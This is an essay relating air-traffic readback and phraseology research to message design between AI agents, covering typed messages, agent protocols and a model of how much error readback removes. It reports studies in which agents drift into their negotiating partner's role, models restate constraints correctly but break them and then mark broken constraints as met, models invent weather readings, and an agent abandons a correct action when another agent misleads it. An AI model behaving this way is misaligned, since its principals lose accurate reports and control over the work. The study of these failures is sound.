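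A few examples look more dangerous. One pilot read back an instruction as "One seventy, for six, twenty-one twenty." The controller had to work out that 170 was a speed or a heading, that the aircraft was descending to 6,000 feet, and that 2120 was part of its call sign. The pilot who said "leaving 310 for 270" also didn't label his numbers. But Prinzo's percentages don't separate such cases from an extra "your", so they can't show how often a listener misunderstood.

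Language background affects which errors pilots make. Qiong Wu, Brett Molesworth and Dominique Estival studied 18 hours of radio traffic at Sydney airport, comparing 132 transmissions from pilots with accented English with 141 from pilots who sounded like native speakers. Dolan (2019) reports in *Study sheds light on the role of language background in miscommunication* that both groups omitted about the same number of items from their readbacks. Only the pilots with accented English read items back incorrectly, and only their error rate rose as instructions got longer.

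The two groups did not differ significantly in their errors with numbers, but accented pilots made significantly more errors with words. This is a problem for standard phraseology, since its fixed words are supposed to help these pilots most. Wu and colleagues were hopeful that training could concentrate on the words, because phraseology uses a small set of them, while there are many possible numbers. However, the sample is small and comes from a single airport.

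Very little evidence isolates the effect of phraseology on accidents. Neither study compares standard wording with free wording, and that experiment would be hard to run on live traffic. Flying has become safer since the 1970s, but radar, collision warnings and crew training improved over the same years. Koenig gives FAA figures for 1993 in which communication problems contributed to 27 per cent of controllers' operational errors and 15 per cent of near-collisions in the air. The figures give a rough idea of how many incidents clearer communication might prevent, but not how many of those fixed wording would prevent. Prinzo wrote only that incidents "might" fall if people followed standard practice. The case for phraseology rests mainly on accidents and incidents in which ambiguous words clearly did harm. They are a good reason to use it, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many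 accidents it prevents.

### Data link: phrases as coded messages

Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) replace speech with text on a screen. The controller chooses a standard message element, such as an instruction to climb, and fills in the level. ICAO defines the display format, intended use and attributes of each element. A message can combine several elements, and free text is available for anything the standard elements don't cover.

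One of the attributes determines which replies the pilot can send. A clearance allows WILCO, UNABLE or STANDBY, and a yes-or-no question allows AFFIRM, NEGATIVE or STANDBY. STANDBY leaves the exchange open until the pilot gives a final answer. Each message has an identification number, which the reply repeats. If a controller sends a climb clearance and then a route change, the pilot can refuse the first and accept the second without confusion over which reply is which. Pilots don't normally have to read a data-link clearance back, because WILCO refers to a text that both sides have on record.

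The system also controls who may give instructions. At any time, only one ground system, the "current data authority", can hold this kind of dialogue with the aircraft, and it designates the system that will take over next. On the radio, a crew that has just changed controllers has to remember whose instructions to follow.

Data link prevents mishearing but not misreading. The best-known problem is that some crews have overlooked the time in a conditional clearance, such as "AT 1430 CLIMB TO" a given level, and started to climb at once. The text reached the cockpit intact in these cases, and the crew could honestly reply WILCO because the reply contains nothing about what the pilot is about to do. Controllers can reduce the risk by starting the message with an instruction to maintain the present level.

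### Free text, restricted language and schemas for agents

Most messages between AI agents are free text. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) compare free text with formal permission languages for telling an agent what it may do. Free text can express nuance and suits people without technical training. But the meaning of a term such as "sensitive data" depends on context, and South and colleagues consider free text too unreliable as the only safeguard. Conventional software can enforce formal permissions exactly. These permissions work well for things that can be listed, such as folders and databases, but badly for open-ended tasks. They also grow long, and engineers have to rewrite them for each new system.

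Restricted natural language lies in between. It uses ordinary sentences but gives certain words fixed meanings. ICAO writes Annex 10 this way, using "shall" for binding standards and "should" for recommendations. A team that builds agents could reserve "must not" for binding conditions and "approved" for approvals in the database. People could still read the messages without special tools, and the harness could search for the reserved words.

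However, nothing makes a language model stick to the definitions. It may use "approved" in the everyday sense, or turn "must not" into "should avoid" when it summarises. An agent may have only a paragraph in its prompt to go on, rather than the years a pilot has spent learning the difference between "roger" and "wilco".

South and colleagues recommend combining natural language with formal rules. A user writes, for example, that an agent may work in the folders for one project but not in those with financial data. A model translates this into formal rules, the user corrects and approves them, and ordinary code enforces them. Natural-language instructions still guide the agent on the task itself. Misunderstandings would now arise in the translation, and South and colleagues leave its accuracy for later work.

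### From a vague request to a typed message

Suppose the orchestrator at the online shop had sent its subagent a vaguer request: "Sort out Tuesday's double charges and check with finance on the big ones." Almost every part of it is ambiguous.

| Words in the request | Possible readings | Field in a typed message |
|---|---|---|
| "Sort out" | Find the charges, prepare refunds, or pay them | `action: prepare_refunds` |
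| "Tuesday's" | This week or last, in any time zone | `from: 2026-10-13 09:00 UTC`, `to: 2026-10-13 11:30 UTC` |
| "double charges" | Two charges for one order, or two similar orders | `match: same_order_id` |
| "check with finance" | Tell them, ask for a view, or wait for approval | `approval_from: finance_lead` |
| "the big ones" | Any amount at all | `approval_above: 200 EUR` |

The typed message would also have an identifier and a short list of permitted replies, as on data link: will comply, unable (with a reason), or a question. The harness can send "received" by itself when a message arrives, but only the subagent can accept the job with "will comply", so the orchestrator should never treat a delivery receipt as an acceptance. An approval should be a separate message type that only the finance system can create.

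This removes a lot of guesswork, but the message still doesn't mention the wholesale customers. The designer could add a required `exclusions` field. The orchestrator could still enter "none", and the message would pass every check, but the log would then contain a specific false statement, which is easier to trace than an omission.

Other gaps are harder to close with fields. A customer might be due two refunds of €150, each below the threshold, and the schema can't express whether the manager would want finance to review them together. Another customer may already have got the money back through their bank. The field `match` has a value for charges with the same order number, but the payment fault might also have created a second order with a different number. If no value fits, a model may pick the nearest one, and the message won't show that there was a problem.

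One remedy is a free-text field for the purpose of the job, such as "customers should end up paying once for what they bought". This brings back some ambiguity, but it gives the subagent a basis for reasoning about a case that fits none of the fields, and for asking a question. Aviation rules make the same compromise by allowing plain language when no standard phrase fits.

### LACP and the limits of an envelope

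KQML and FIPA-ACL, agent languages from the 1990s, already labelled each message by its purpose. *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2025) proposes a modern version with three layers, modelled on telecommunications. One layer carries the intention of a message. Another handles signatures, sequence numbers and transaction numbers, so that a repeated message doesn't trigger the same action twice. The third delivers the message over whatever network is available.

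LACP has three core message types. PLAN expresses an intention, ACT calls a tool, and OBSERVE returns a status and a result. Each carries an identifier for the intention it serves, so a result can be matched to its request. ACT can also include a deadline and a cost limit. But PLAN requires only that identifier, a role, and a field called `natural_language`, so the vague refund request would still contain "sort out", even in a signed and numbered message. No core type is specifically for granting permission or refusing a job.

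Li and colleagues built a prototype of LACP and sent it 10,000 requests. Signing and checking added about 0.03 milliseconds to each. The smallest messages grew to six times their size, but those of about 2,000 bytes grew by only 30 per cent. In a second test, an agent built with a popular framework used a calculator on a separate server. These results show that the protocol works and adds little overhead. Li and colleagues did not test whether agents understood each other better, although ambiguity is one of the problems they want LACP to solve.

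### Making an agent declare its role

There is better evidence for one very simple field. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied an error in which an agent drops its own role and starts to talk like its partner. Customer agents negotiated with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. In one, the customer's agent began to put together a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted. Echoing occurred in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of deal, and began after seven or eight turns on average.

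The usual measure of success would not have revealed the problem, since 93 per cent of conversations ended in a completed deal. Explicitly telling an agent that it represented only the customer did not fix the problem in the models most prone to it. More reasoning did not fix it either, and the rate was about 33 per cent at low, medium and high effort.

Shekkizhar and colleagues then required each agent to reply in two fields, `role` and `message`. Echoing fell below 10 per cent in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models they tested but did not disappear. The harness passed only the `message` field to the other agent, so the `role` field seems to have worked by making the sender restate its role before each reply, whereas a radio call sign mainly informs the listener.

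The result has limits. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 seldom echoed even without the extra field, so they had little room to improve. Shekkizhar and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations, out of this test because they had run into failures when Gemini models had to combine tools with structured replies. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, adding one field is such a small change that a designer whose agents hold long conversations has good reason to try it.

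### Language models that sound like controllers

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly direct test of whether agents that learned phraseology as well as controllers do would also give the right instructions. The researchers transcribed the radio traffic of a light aircraft on a tour of San Francisco Bay and gave the pilot's 36 messages, one at a time, to nine language models playing the controller. They used five prompts, ranging from a bare description of the role to a long list of rules and examples. GPT-5.5 graded a selection of the replies from 1 to 5.

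The models averaged about 4.1 for both call sign handling and brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who graded 180 of the replies scored them about a point higher than GPT-5.5 did, but also gave correctness the lowest score. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades while marking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent grading would be. Giving the models a full transcript from another flight made their replies more like a real controller's, but not significantly more correct.

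More rules did not help. The three lightest prompts did best, and replies under the longest one were about a third less similar to the real controller's. Under that prompt, models drifted into answering "Roger" even when the pilot needed a clearance or a new frequency. Each "Roger" then became part of the conversation and made the next one more likely. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, most of the loss disappeared. But the real transcript contained wind and pressure readings, and the models began to make up readings of their own.

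The models had no radar or live weather, and a human controller would also do badly under those conditions. Six of the nine were fairly small open models, and newer systems have overtaken the other three. The gap between form and content is still a warning for anyone who judges agents by how well their messages follow a format. People use correct phraseology as a cue when deciding whom to trust, and a model can produce it without any information about where the aircraft is. Ghazanfari and colleagues also point out that their pilot was a fixed recording. A real pilot could have questioned a wrong instruction, but in this test the error stayed in the conversation.

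## Requiring a readback and checking it: the rule and its record among people

In a recording from an American control centre, a controller told a pilot to "descend and maintain one two thousand". The pilot read back "two thousand", an altitude 10,000 feet lower. The controller didn't notice the error and went on to give the pilot the local air pressure, so the check failed even though the instruction was in standard phraseology and the pilot had read it back.

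This exchange comes from *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993), which counted how often readbacks go wrong and how often controllers catch the mistake. Controllers missed 11 per cent of the errors in that count and left 92 per cent uncorrected in a later one. Anyone who wants to copy the practice needs to know which figure to believe, because a readback that the sender rarely checks takes time and adds little safety.

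### What a pilot must read back

The international rule is paragraph 3.7.3 of ICAO's *Annex 11* (2018), which contains the standards for air traffic services. Pilots must read back the safety-related parts of any clearance or instruction that they receive by voice. They must always read back:

- route clearances
- any clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of, cross or taxi back along a runway
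- the runway in use, altimeter settings and transponder codes (the four digits that identify an aircraft on radar)
- instructions about level, heading and speed, and transition levels (where pilots change from one way of measuring height to another).

Pilots may either read back other clearances and instructions or acknowledge them. An acknowledgement has to make clear that they have understood and will comply, so "wilco" is enough but "roger" isn't. Drivers of vehicles on runways and taxiways also have to read back safety-related instructions.

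The controller has to listen to the readback and "take immediate action to correct any discrepancies". The rule doesn't require the controller to reply if the readback is correct, so pilots usually take silence as confirmation. But they would also hear silence if the controller was distracted or another transmission had blocked the readback.

ICAO first published Annex 11 in 1950, and its table of amendments lists "read-back of clearances" among the changes that applied from 1 November 2001. Pilots were reading clearances back long before this change to the standard, as the KLM copilot did at Tenerife in 1977. According to Cardosi, pilots in the United States in the early 1990s were only encouraged to read back key information, and "roger" was a common reply when the frequency was busy.

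### What the recordings of the 1990s contain

Cardosi's analysts, a former controller and three pilots, listened to 47 hours of recordings from eight American centres that handle aircraft en route between airports. About half came from busy periods and half from moderately busy ones. The analysts counted 3,576 clearances, using the term broadly to include changes of radio frequency. They recorded a readback error when the pilot said something different from the controller, such as another number, direction or place. If the pilot only left something out, they recorded a partial readback instead.

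Pilots read back 71 per cent of the clearances in full and 12 per cent in part. They made 27 errors in 3,576 clearances, and controllers missed three. The error rate was therefore 0.76 per cent, or about one clearance in 132, before hearback and 0.08 per cent, or about one in 1,200, after it. If the count is right, controllers caught eight out of nine errors by listening.

However, the analysts could detect a misunderstanding on tape only if the pilot said something wrong. Pilots answered six per cent of the clearances with only an acknowledgement such as "roger", and some of them may have misheard. The analysts also didn't follow flights from one controller's recording to the next, so they would have missed many of the consequences.

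The following year, Cardosi (1994) repeated the exercise in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, using 48 hours of recordings from ten airport towers. In 8,444 messages, pilots made 19 readback errors and controllers missed seven of them, or 37 per cent. The error rate was 0.23 per cent before hearback and 0.08 per cent after it. The rate after hearback matches the one for en route traffic, but pilots at the towers gave far fewer readbacks. Controllers had no readback to check for about a third of messages, because pilots answered 27 per cent with only an acknowledgement and another 7 per cent by clicking the microphone button.

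A third study, by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold (1993), covered 42 hours of approach control, which handles aircraft arriving at and leaving busy airports. According to Cardosi's summary, fewer than one per cent of readbacks were wrong, but controllers corrected only about half of the errors.

The differences between these studies rest on very few errors. Controllers missed three of 27 errors on the en route tapes, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 29 per cent for the true miss rate. Tower controllers missed seven of 19, which gives an interval of 16 to 62 per cent. These intervals overlap, so the counts don't establish that en route controllers listen better. Cardosi also considered the errors too few to explain why controllers miss them.

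### Why a later study found that controllers missed 92 per cent

*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) compares these low error rates with a study of approach control that found a 6 per cent error rate, with controllers missing 92 per cent of the errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain the gap. They cite a 2009 report for the approach control figures, but these come from an earlier report by the same team, *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006).

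Prinzo and colleagues studied 52 hours of recordings from the five busiest approach control facilities in the United States, all made at peak times between October 2003 and February 2004. They paired 11,159 controller messages with the pilots' replies and found 723 errors in 688 replies. Controllers left 665 of those errors uncorrected.

Their definition of an error was much stricter than Cardosi's. If a controller says "climb and maintain one two thousand", the reply "twelve" is an error in their coding guide because it omits "thousand", and "up to twelve thousand" is an error because it replaces "climb and maintain". A controller on a crowded frequency would have little reason to interrupt either pilot. Omissions made up 64 per cent of errors, and controllers corrected only eight of 461.

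Prinzo and colleagues also scored readbacks more leniently, forgiving some missing words and partly repeated numbers. The error rate fell from 6.2 to 1.3 per cent, not far above the rates from the 1990s. Most of the gap therefore comes from how errors are defined.

The definition explains less of the difference in missed errors. In 128 cases the pilot read back a wrong number, which Cardosi would also have counted. Controllers corrected 38 of these, or 30 per cent. Even when the wrong number was an altitude, they corrected only four out of 13.

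| Recordings | Messages | Errors | Uncorrected | Errors per 100 messages before hearback | After hearback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route (Cardosi) | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Tower (Cardosi) | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Approach and departure (Prinzo and colleagues), all errors | 11,159 | 723 | 665 (92%) | 6.48 | 5.96 |
| The same recordings, wrong numbers only | 11,159 | 128 | 90 (70%) | 1.15 | 0.81 |

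Traffic may account for part of the remaining gap, since Prinzo and colleagues asked only for peak periods and Cardosi included quieter ones. The analysts' methods may matter too. Cardosi's analysts listened for errors and wrote down those they found, so they could have missed the same slips as the controllers, which would make the controllers look better than they were. Prinzo and colleagues worked from a full written transcript, in which a wrong digit is easier to see.

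Some of the uncorrected readback errors may have been harmless, because a controller also has a radar display and may have seen that the aircraft was doing the right thing. Cardosi made some allowance for harmless errors. For example, one pilot read back that he would cross runway 29 Right when the tower controller had said 29 Left. He had just landed on 29 Right, so Cardosi treated the reply as a slip of the tongue and left it out of the count.

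The 92 per cent figure is a poor measure of dangerous errors, but 11 per cent is too optimistic for planning. A designer should expect a busy person to miss a large share of wrong readbacks, quite possibly more than half.

*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), the team's next report, returned to en route traffic with 51 hours of recordings from 2006, and this time counted omissions separately from substitutions and reorderings. Omissions alone appeared in 67.4 per cent of the pilots' replies, and 4.0 per cent contained a substitution or reordering. Some replies in the smaller group used slang, such as "nineteen zip" for the frequency 119.0. Yet pilots gave more full readbacks than in Cardosi's sample, so a readback could count as full and still contain an omission.

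However, omissions aren't always trivial. An instruction to hold short of a runway keeps an aircraft out of the path of others that are landing or taking off. In recordings of 220 such instructions, Chen and colleagues found that pilots read back 199 completely and 12 in part. For the other nine, pilots mentioned neither the runway nor the instruction to hold short, and controllers followed up on only five. A useful count would separate omissions that could change what the aircraft does from those that only change the wording.

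### How much to put in one message

Longer messages produce more errors, but splitting them helps only if the error rate per message rises faster than the amount of information. Two short messages give the pilot two chances to make a mistake.

Cardosi measured length in elements, meaning pieces of information the pilot has to remember, not counting the call sign. "Fly heading 090" has one element. "Turn left heading 090" has two, because the pilot could also turn right.

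Pilots made errors in 0.4 per cent of clearances with one element, about 0.65 per cent of those with two and 1.4 per cent of those with four. Splitting a four-element clearance into two pairs would therefore barely have reduced the risk of error, since two risks of 0.65 per cent add up to 1.3 per cent. But clearances with five or more elements had an error rate of 4 to 5 per cent, and accounted for 26 per cent of the errors despite being only 4 per cent of the total. Cardosi advised controllers to put no more than four pieces of information in an unexpected message. The advice is sensible, though it relies on only seven errors in the longest clearances.

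Prinzo and colleagues had far more errors to work with and found a similar pattern. They counted topics, such as altitude, heading or speed.

| Topics in the message | Replies with an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 25.7% |

Three messages with one topic each would carry a combined risk of about 11 per cent, higher than for one message with three topics. But splitting a message with four topics into two messages with two topics each would roughly halve the risk, from 25.7 to 12 per cent. These figures include omissions, and the effect was clear only for arriving aircraft. In the 2009 report, Prinzo and colleagues recommended at most three topics in a message, with route clearances sent separately.

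A designer shouldn't copy "three" or "four" into another system, because studies measure transmissions in different units. Cardosi and colleagues (1996) counted five pieces of information in one transmission, and Prinzo and colleagues gave the same transmission a complexity score of 11.

Length also doesn't fully explain the errors, since it had little effect in the tower recordings. Pilots there made no errors in messages with nine or more elements, although they read back 80 per cent of them at least in part. Cardosi suggests that these pilots often knew what to expect, which would make a long message easier to remember. They had heard the airport's recorded information and the controller's instructions to other aircraft, and many knew the local procedures.

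Recordings can't fully separate the effect of a message's length from the effect of its circumstances, since controllers may send long messages at moments that are difficult anyway. Experimenters can address this by choosing the length of each message. Judith Bürki-Cohen tested pilots' memory for clearances with three, four or five pieces of information, given in different formats. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998) reports that both complexity and format affected how well the pilots remembered the clearances, which supports the explanation that memory is the limiting factor.

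### How the check fails

The simplest failure is that the pilot gives no readback. In one en route exchange, a pilot answered a frequency change with "roger" and then had to call back to ask for the frequency. This was easy to fix because the pilot knew he didn't have it, whereas a pilot who confidently remembers the wrong heading has no reason to call.

Pilots can also rely too heavily on the controller. Cardosi notes that some pilots who aren't sure what they heard read back their best guess and hope the controller will correct it if necessary. The controller hears an ordinary readback, with no sign that the pilot is unsure. Asking the controller to "say again" takes longer but is safer. Pilots did this 51 times on the en route tapes, nearly twice the number of readback errors. A system that discourages questions to save time may therefore do more harm than its error count suggests.

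Controllers have other work to do while they listen to a readback, and may already be thinking about the next aircraft. One controller gave an altitude, an air pressure setting and a speed of 200 knots "for spacing". The pilot read back 300 knots and also got the pressure wrong. The controller corrected the pressure, which came last, and missed the speed. Cardosi concludes that it is unrealistic to expect controllers to catch every error on top of their other duties. The tapes contain no direct measure of workload, so they can't show how quickly performance falls as traffic increases.

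Expectation affects both pilots and controllers. A controller told one approaching crew, "change runway, one six left, cleared to land", and the pilot replied, "cleared to land one six right". The controller had paused before the change but hadn't stressed it. Familiarity helps pilots with long routine messages but hinders them when one detail is different.

Sometimes the wrong aircraft answers an instruction. At one tower, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the nearer one to land, but the other accepted the clearance. The nearer aircraft landed without incident. Prinzo and colleagues found four such cases in their recordings. In one, a pilot accepted a new frequency meant for another aircraft and switched to it before the controller could intervene. The wrong pilot may repeat the instruction perfectly, so the controller has to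 check who is speaking as well as what they say.

Checks on an aircraft's identity were often weak. On the en route tapes, pilots answered 29 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 62 per cent of these mismatches went uncorrected. At the towers, about half of the 81 mismatches went uncorrected. No mismatch led to a serious problem, and controllers could often recognise the pilot's voice or infer the aircraft from the context. But people who are used to ignoring mismatched call signs are less likely to react when a mismatch matters.

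A readback also doesn't help when the pilot correctly repeats the controller's own mistake, as happened in some of the incident reports. *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, which covers more than 48 hours of recordings from twelve towers, uses the term "conceptual errors" for cases such as a controller sending a pilot to the wrong runway or a pilot dialing the wrong frequency. In the second case, the pilot may have read the assigned frequency back correctly, because a readback confirms only what someone has said.

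That study advises pilots to read back hold-short instructions and frequency changes even when they are sure of them. ICAO's list of items that pilots must always read back doesn't include frequencies, although they accounted for 11 of the 27 readback errors on the en route tapes, more than any other type. The list is still defensible if it is based more on how serious an error would be than on how often it happens. A pilot who calls on the wrong frequency usually finds out within seconds, while a pilot who descends to the wrong altitude may not.

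### How often a missed error leads to danger

Most missed readback errors do no harm, because other safeguards remain. In one of the tower recordings, a controller told a pilot departing from runway 12 to turn to a heading of 135 degrees. The pilot confused the two numbers and read back a heading of 120. The controller missed the error but later saw that the aircraft was off course and corrected its heading.

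Chen and colleagues estimated how often a missed readback error contributes to a runway incursion, where an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation. An earlier analysis had attributed 129 American incursions over six years to readback errors. Chen and colleagues assumed 500 towers with two frequencies each, one readback error per hour on each frequency, and controllers who missed 40 per cent of the errors. These figures give one incursion for every 163,000 missed errors, or one for about every 41 million instructions.

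The estimate probably understates the risk of each missed error. It assumes that every tower has an error every hour, day and night, but the hourly rate comes from recordings that left out the quietest periods. If there were fewer missed errors than assumed, each one was more likely to lead to an incursion. The estimate also leaves out other dangers, such as two aircraft at the same altitude. It still shows that a small risk per error can add up to a serious total, because controllers give so many instructions.

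None of these studies compares traffic that uses readbacks with similar traffic that doesn't, so they show how many errors controllers corrected but not how many accidents would have happened otherwise. Some of the 24 errors that en route controllers caught would have shown up on radar anyway. Others may have been slips of the tongue by pilots who had understood the instruction. But saying a number aloud may help a pilot remember it even if nobody checks the readback, and a count of corrections doesn't include that benefit.

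### Telephone orders and test results in hospitals

In 2003 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, made readback a national patient safety goal for telephone orders and critical test results. The person who takes the call writes the message down and reads the note back, so the caller checks the same note that staff will use to treat the patient. A pilot, by contrast, can read back a frequency correctly and then dial a different one.

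Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) tested readback on laboratory results that staff reported by telephone. They found 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5 per cent. This is direct evidence that readback catches mistakes in ordinary hospital work, and the extra step takes only seconds. The rate can't be compared with the aviation figures because the messages and the definitions of an error differ.

We also can't tell from the study how many patients the readbacks protected. Without a readback, a doctor might still have questioned an implausible result, or seen the correct one in the patient's record before acting. The study counted only errors found during the call, so it left out any that the caller missed, the same weakness that the aviation recordings exposed. Nor would a readback catch a result that the laboratory had attached to the wrong patient before the call, because the nurse could read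 it back perfectly and the caller would confirm it.

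## Using readback between AI agents

When a pilot reads back "one zero thousand", the controller learns that the pilot heard the number correctly over the radio and remembered it. A subagent that repeats an instruction shows much less, because the harness delivered the text intact and a language model can copy an instruction and still act on it incorrectly. A readback between agents is useful only if it contains something the receiver would probably get wrong if it had misread the message.

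### Why copying proves little

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) points out that Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication deals with how accurately a signal arrives. A verbatim readback tests only whether the signal arrived accurately, but two parties can receive the same signal and give it different meanings.

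Models can also copy text that they should have learned from. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language models that had just made a tool call and received an error message. On 19 per cent of the test items, they repeated the failed call exactly, though they had never produced it before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, and the error message did little to counter it.

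The most direct evidence comes from *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026). Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight hard constraints each. Over six turns, a user pressed each model to make its proposal more novel or add another component. After each of the first five turns, the model received a separate request to repeat the constraints word for word, with the brief still in its input. The restatements were 97.3 per cent accurate.

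The proposals departed from the constraints anyway. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of final proposals that stretched or broke at least one constraint ranged from 7.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as a stricter judge, the range was 42.1 to 98.7 per cent. Most of the departures that Opus found were stretches, and human raters saw an outright violation in 36.6 per cent of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7 per cent of those written in a single turn. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the restatement test could not show which proposals complied, because every run passed it unless a length limit had cut the answer short.

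The models' own checklists were no better. In 229 cases a model listed a constraint that its proposal had departed from, and it marked the constraint as met in 223 of those cases and as broken in none.

Nobody pushes a refund subagent to be more novel, so it may depart from its instructions much less often. But a correct readback at the start of a job is still weak evidence of what the agent will do an hour later.

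In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to respect constraints in recipes made it worse at reporting them. An agent like that could obey a condition but leave it out of its readback, giving the sender a false alarm.

### What the receiver could return instead

For the double charges at the online shop, the subagent could reply in several ways.

| Readback | What the subagent returns | What it could expose | Where it falls short |
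|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The orchestrator's two sentences | Text lost or altered on the way | The subagent has copied words it misread |
| In its own words | "Customers who paid twice get the second payment back. I prepare the refunds, and finance decides on any above €200 before payment." | A misread purpose or condition | The restatement is as vague as the original |
| Planned actions | "I will prepare 214 refunds, 31 of them for wholesale customers. I will not pay anything out or contact customers." | Consequences that the orchestrator didn't foresee | The list leaves out the detail that matters |
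| Values | `approval_above: 200 EUR`, `refunds: 214`, `payments_issued: 0` | Any difference from the source, which code can find | The source is wrong or has no such field |

The wholesale orders would have appeared only in the list of actions, and only after the subagent had searched the database. An orchestrator that still had the manager's remark in its context could then have stopped the job. So the best time for a readback between agents may be later than it is on the radio, after the agent has looked at the data but before it takes its first step that is hard to undo.

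The list should also include the actions an agent will not take. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents may invent details missing from an ambiguous message, or treat a prohibition as an instruction to act. Either mistake is easier to spot in a list of intended steps than in a copy of the message.

The agent should also base its restatement on its plan. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a system that does this for people who need formal specifications but can't write them. A model turns a plain-language requirement into a formula about how measured values must behave over time. The system then translates the formula back into plain language, and the person accepts or corrects it. In one case, a projector blind had to stay closed for the next five minutes. The formula was translated back as a requirement that the blind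 be closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The person saw the difference without reading the formula, and the next formula was right.

On 500 requirements, strong models improved from about 89 per cent correct to between 98.0 and 99.2 per cent. When Ye and Yin replaced the corrections with a bare request to try again, most of the gain disappeared. A weaker model improved from 17.6 to 48.0 per cent, but the smallest improved only from 6.8 to 7.8 per cent because it couldn't use the corrections.

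The method works because the restatement comes from the formula that the machine will use. If the system had paraphrased the person's sentence instead, the paraphrase could have been perfect and the formula still wrong. A subagent can likewise describe the database query it is about to run. In Ye and Yin's method, the person who wanted the result also checked the restatement, an advantage that agents often lack. An orchestrator only stands in for that person and may have misunderstood the request itself.

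For code to do the comparing, the source has to be in a form that code can read. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) proposes that a task specification should include the goal, the parts of the system the agent may read or change, and what counts as success. Each operation would also have conditions that must hold before and after it. *GenCoord* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that share physical work in a simulated world. If one agent promises planks and another promises to build something from them, code checks that the two plans fit together before either agent starts. The second agent owes its part of the work only after code has checked that the planks changed hands.

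Alternatively, the receiver can ask questions. *AgentAsk* (2025) adds a small component that asks targeted questions where one agent hands over to another. This can add less overhead than a readback for every message, but the receiver has to notice that something is missing, as with A2A's "input required" state.

### How much error a readback removes

A simple model makes it easier to compare these options. Suppose that receivers misunderstand a fraction *e* of messages. A readback reveals a fraction *r* of those misunderstandings, meaning that it differs visibly from what the sender meant. The checker notices and corrects a fraction *c* of the revealed ones. The readback then removes *erc*, and the rate that remains is

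*e* − *erc* = *e*(1 − *rc*).

If *e* = 2 per cent, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.9, there are 200 misunderstandings in 10,000 messages. The readback reveals 100 of them and the checker catches 90 of those, so 110 remain, or 1.1 per cent of messages. With *r* = 0, all 200 remain, however careful the checker is. The values in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Readback | *r* | *c* | Misunderstandings left, if *e* = 2% |
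|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy of a text message | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0% |
| In own words, careful checker | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| In own words, checker that misses 70%, as busy controllers did with wrong numbers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7% |
| Values compared by code | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4% |

Because *r* and *c* multiply, improving the weaker one lowers the rate more. A perfect checker would lower it only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent. A readback that revealed 90 per cent of misunderstandings would lower it to below 0.4 per cent, even with the same imperfect checker.

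*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) provides some measurements of *e*. The study sent 6,629 short factual questions to five open-weight models, then asked each model which task it had been given, with the intended task, a similar one and "none of these" as options. The models chose wrongly for between 1.7 and 10.7 per cent of the questions, though part of the highest figure came from how that model handled whichever option was listed last. Messages with several conditions may produce very different rates, so a designer needs to measure *e* on the system's own jobs.

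In the same experiment, the model identified the task correctly but still gave a wrong answer in 56.4 per cent of all cases. Readback could not have prevented these errors. About a third of the questions the model misread still got an answer that passed the check, so a designer who looks only at results will undercount misunderstandings.

Yang and colleagues also reduced *e* directly by having a model rewrite messages to remove features that tended to cause misreading. The rate fell from 4.16 to 2.31 per cent, a reduction of 44 per cent. That is about as much as the careful checker in the table achieves, and the receiver doesn't have to reply. Nearly all of the rewrites kept the question and added a line that specified the output, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." It makes sense to fix the message before adding a readback.

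### False alarms and extra messages

The formula leaves out false alarms, which are objections to messages that the receiver understood. Suppose the checker objects to 3 per cent of those messages. In 10,000 messages overall, it would raise 294 false alarms and catch 90 real errors, so about three out of four of its objections would be mistaken.

Some messages between agents will do harm, because the receiver may defer to them. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the local temperature. On its own, the agent correctly chose the weather tool. When a second agent told it that the tool had already run and that it should read the stored messages, the first agent switched to the wrong action. This is a single illustrative trace, but agents in debates also dropped correct answers when others disagreed.

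If *f* is the rate of false alarms and *w* the share of them that turn a correct reading into a wrong one, the remaining rate becomes

*e*(1 − *rc*) + (1 − *e*)*fw*.

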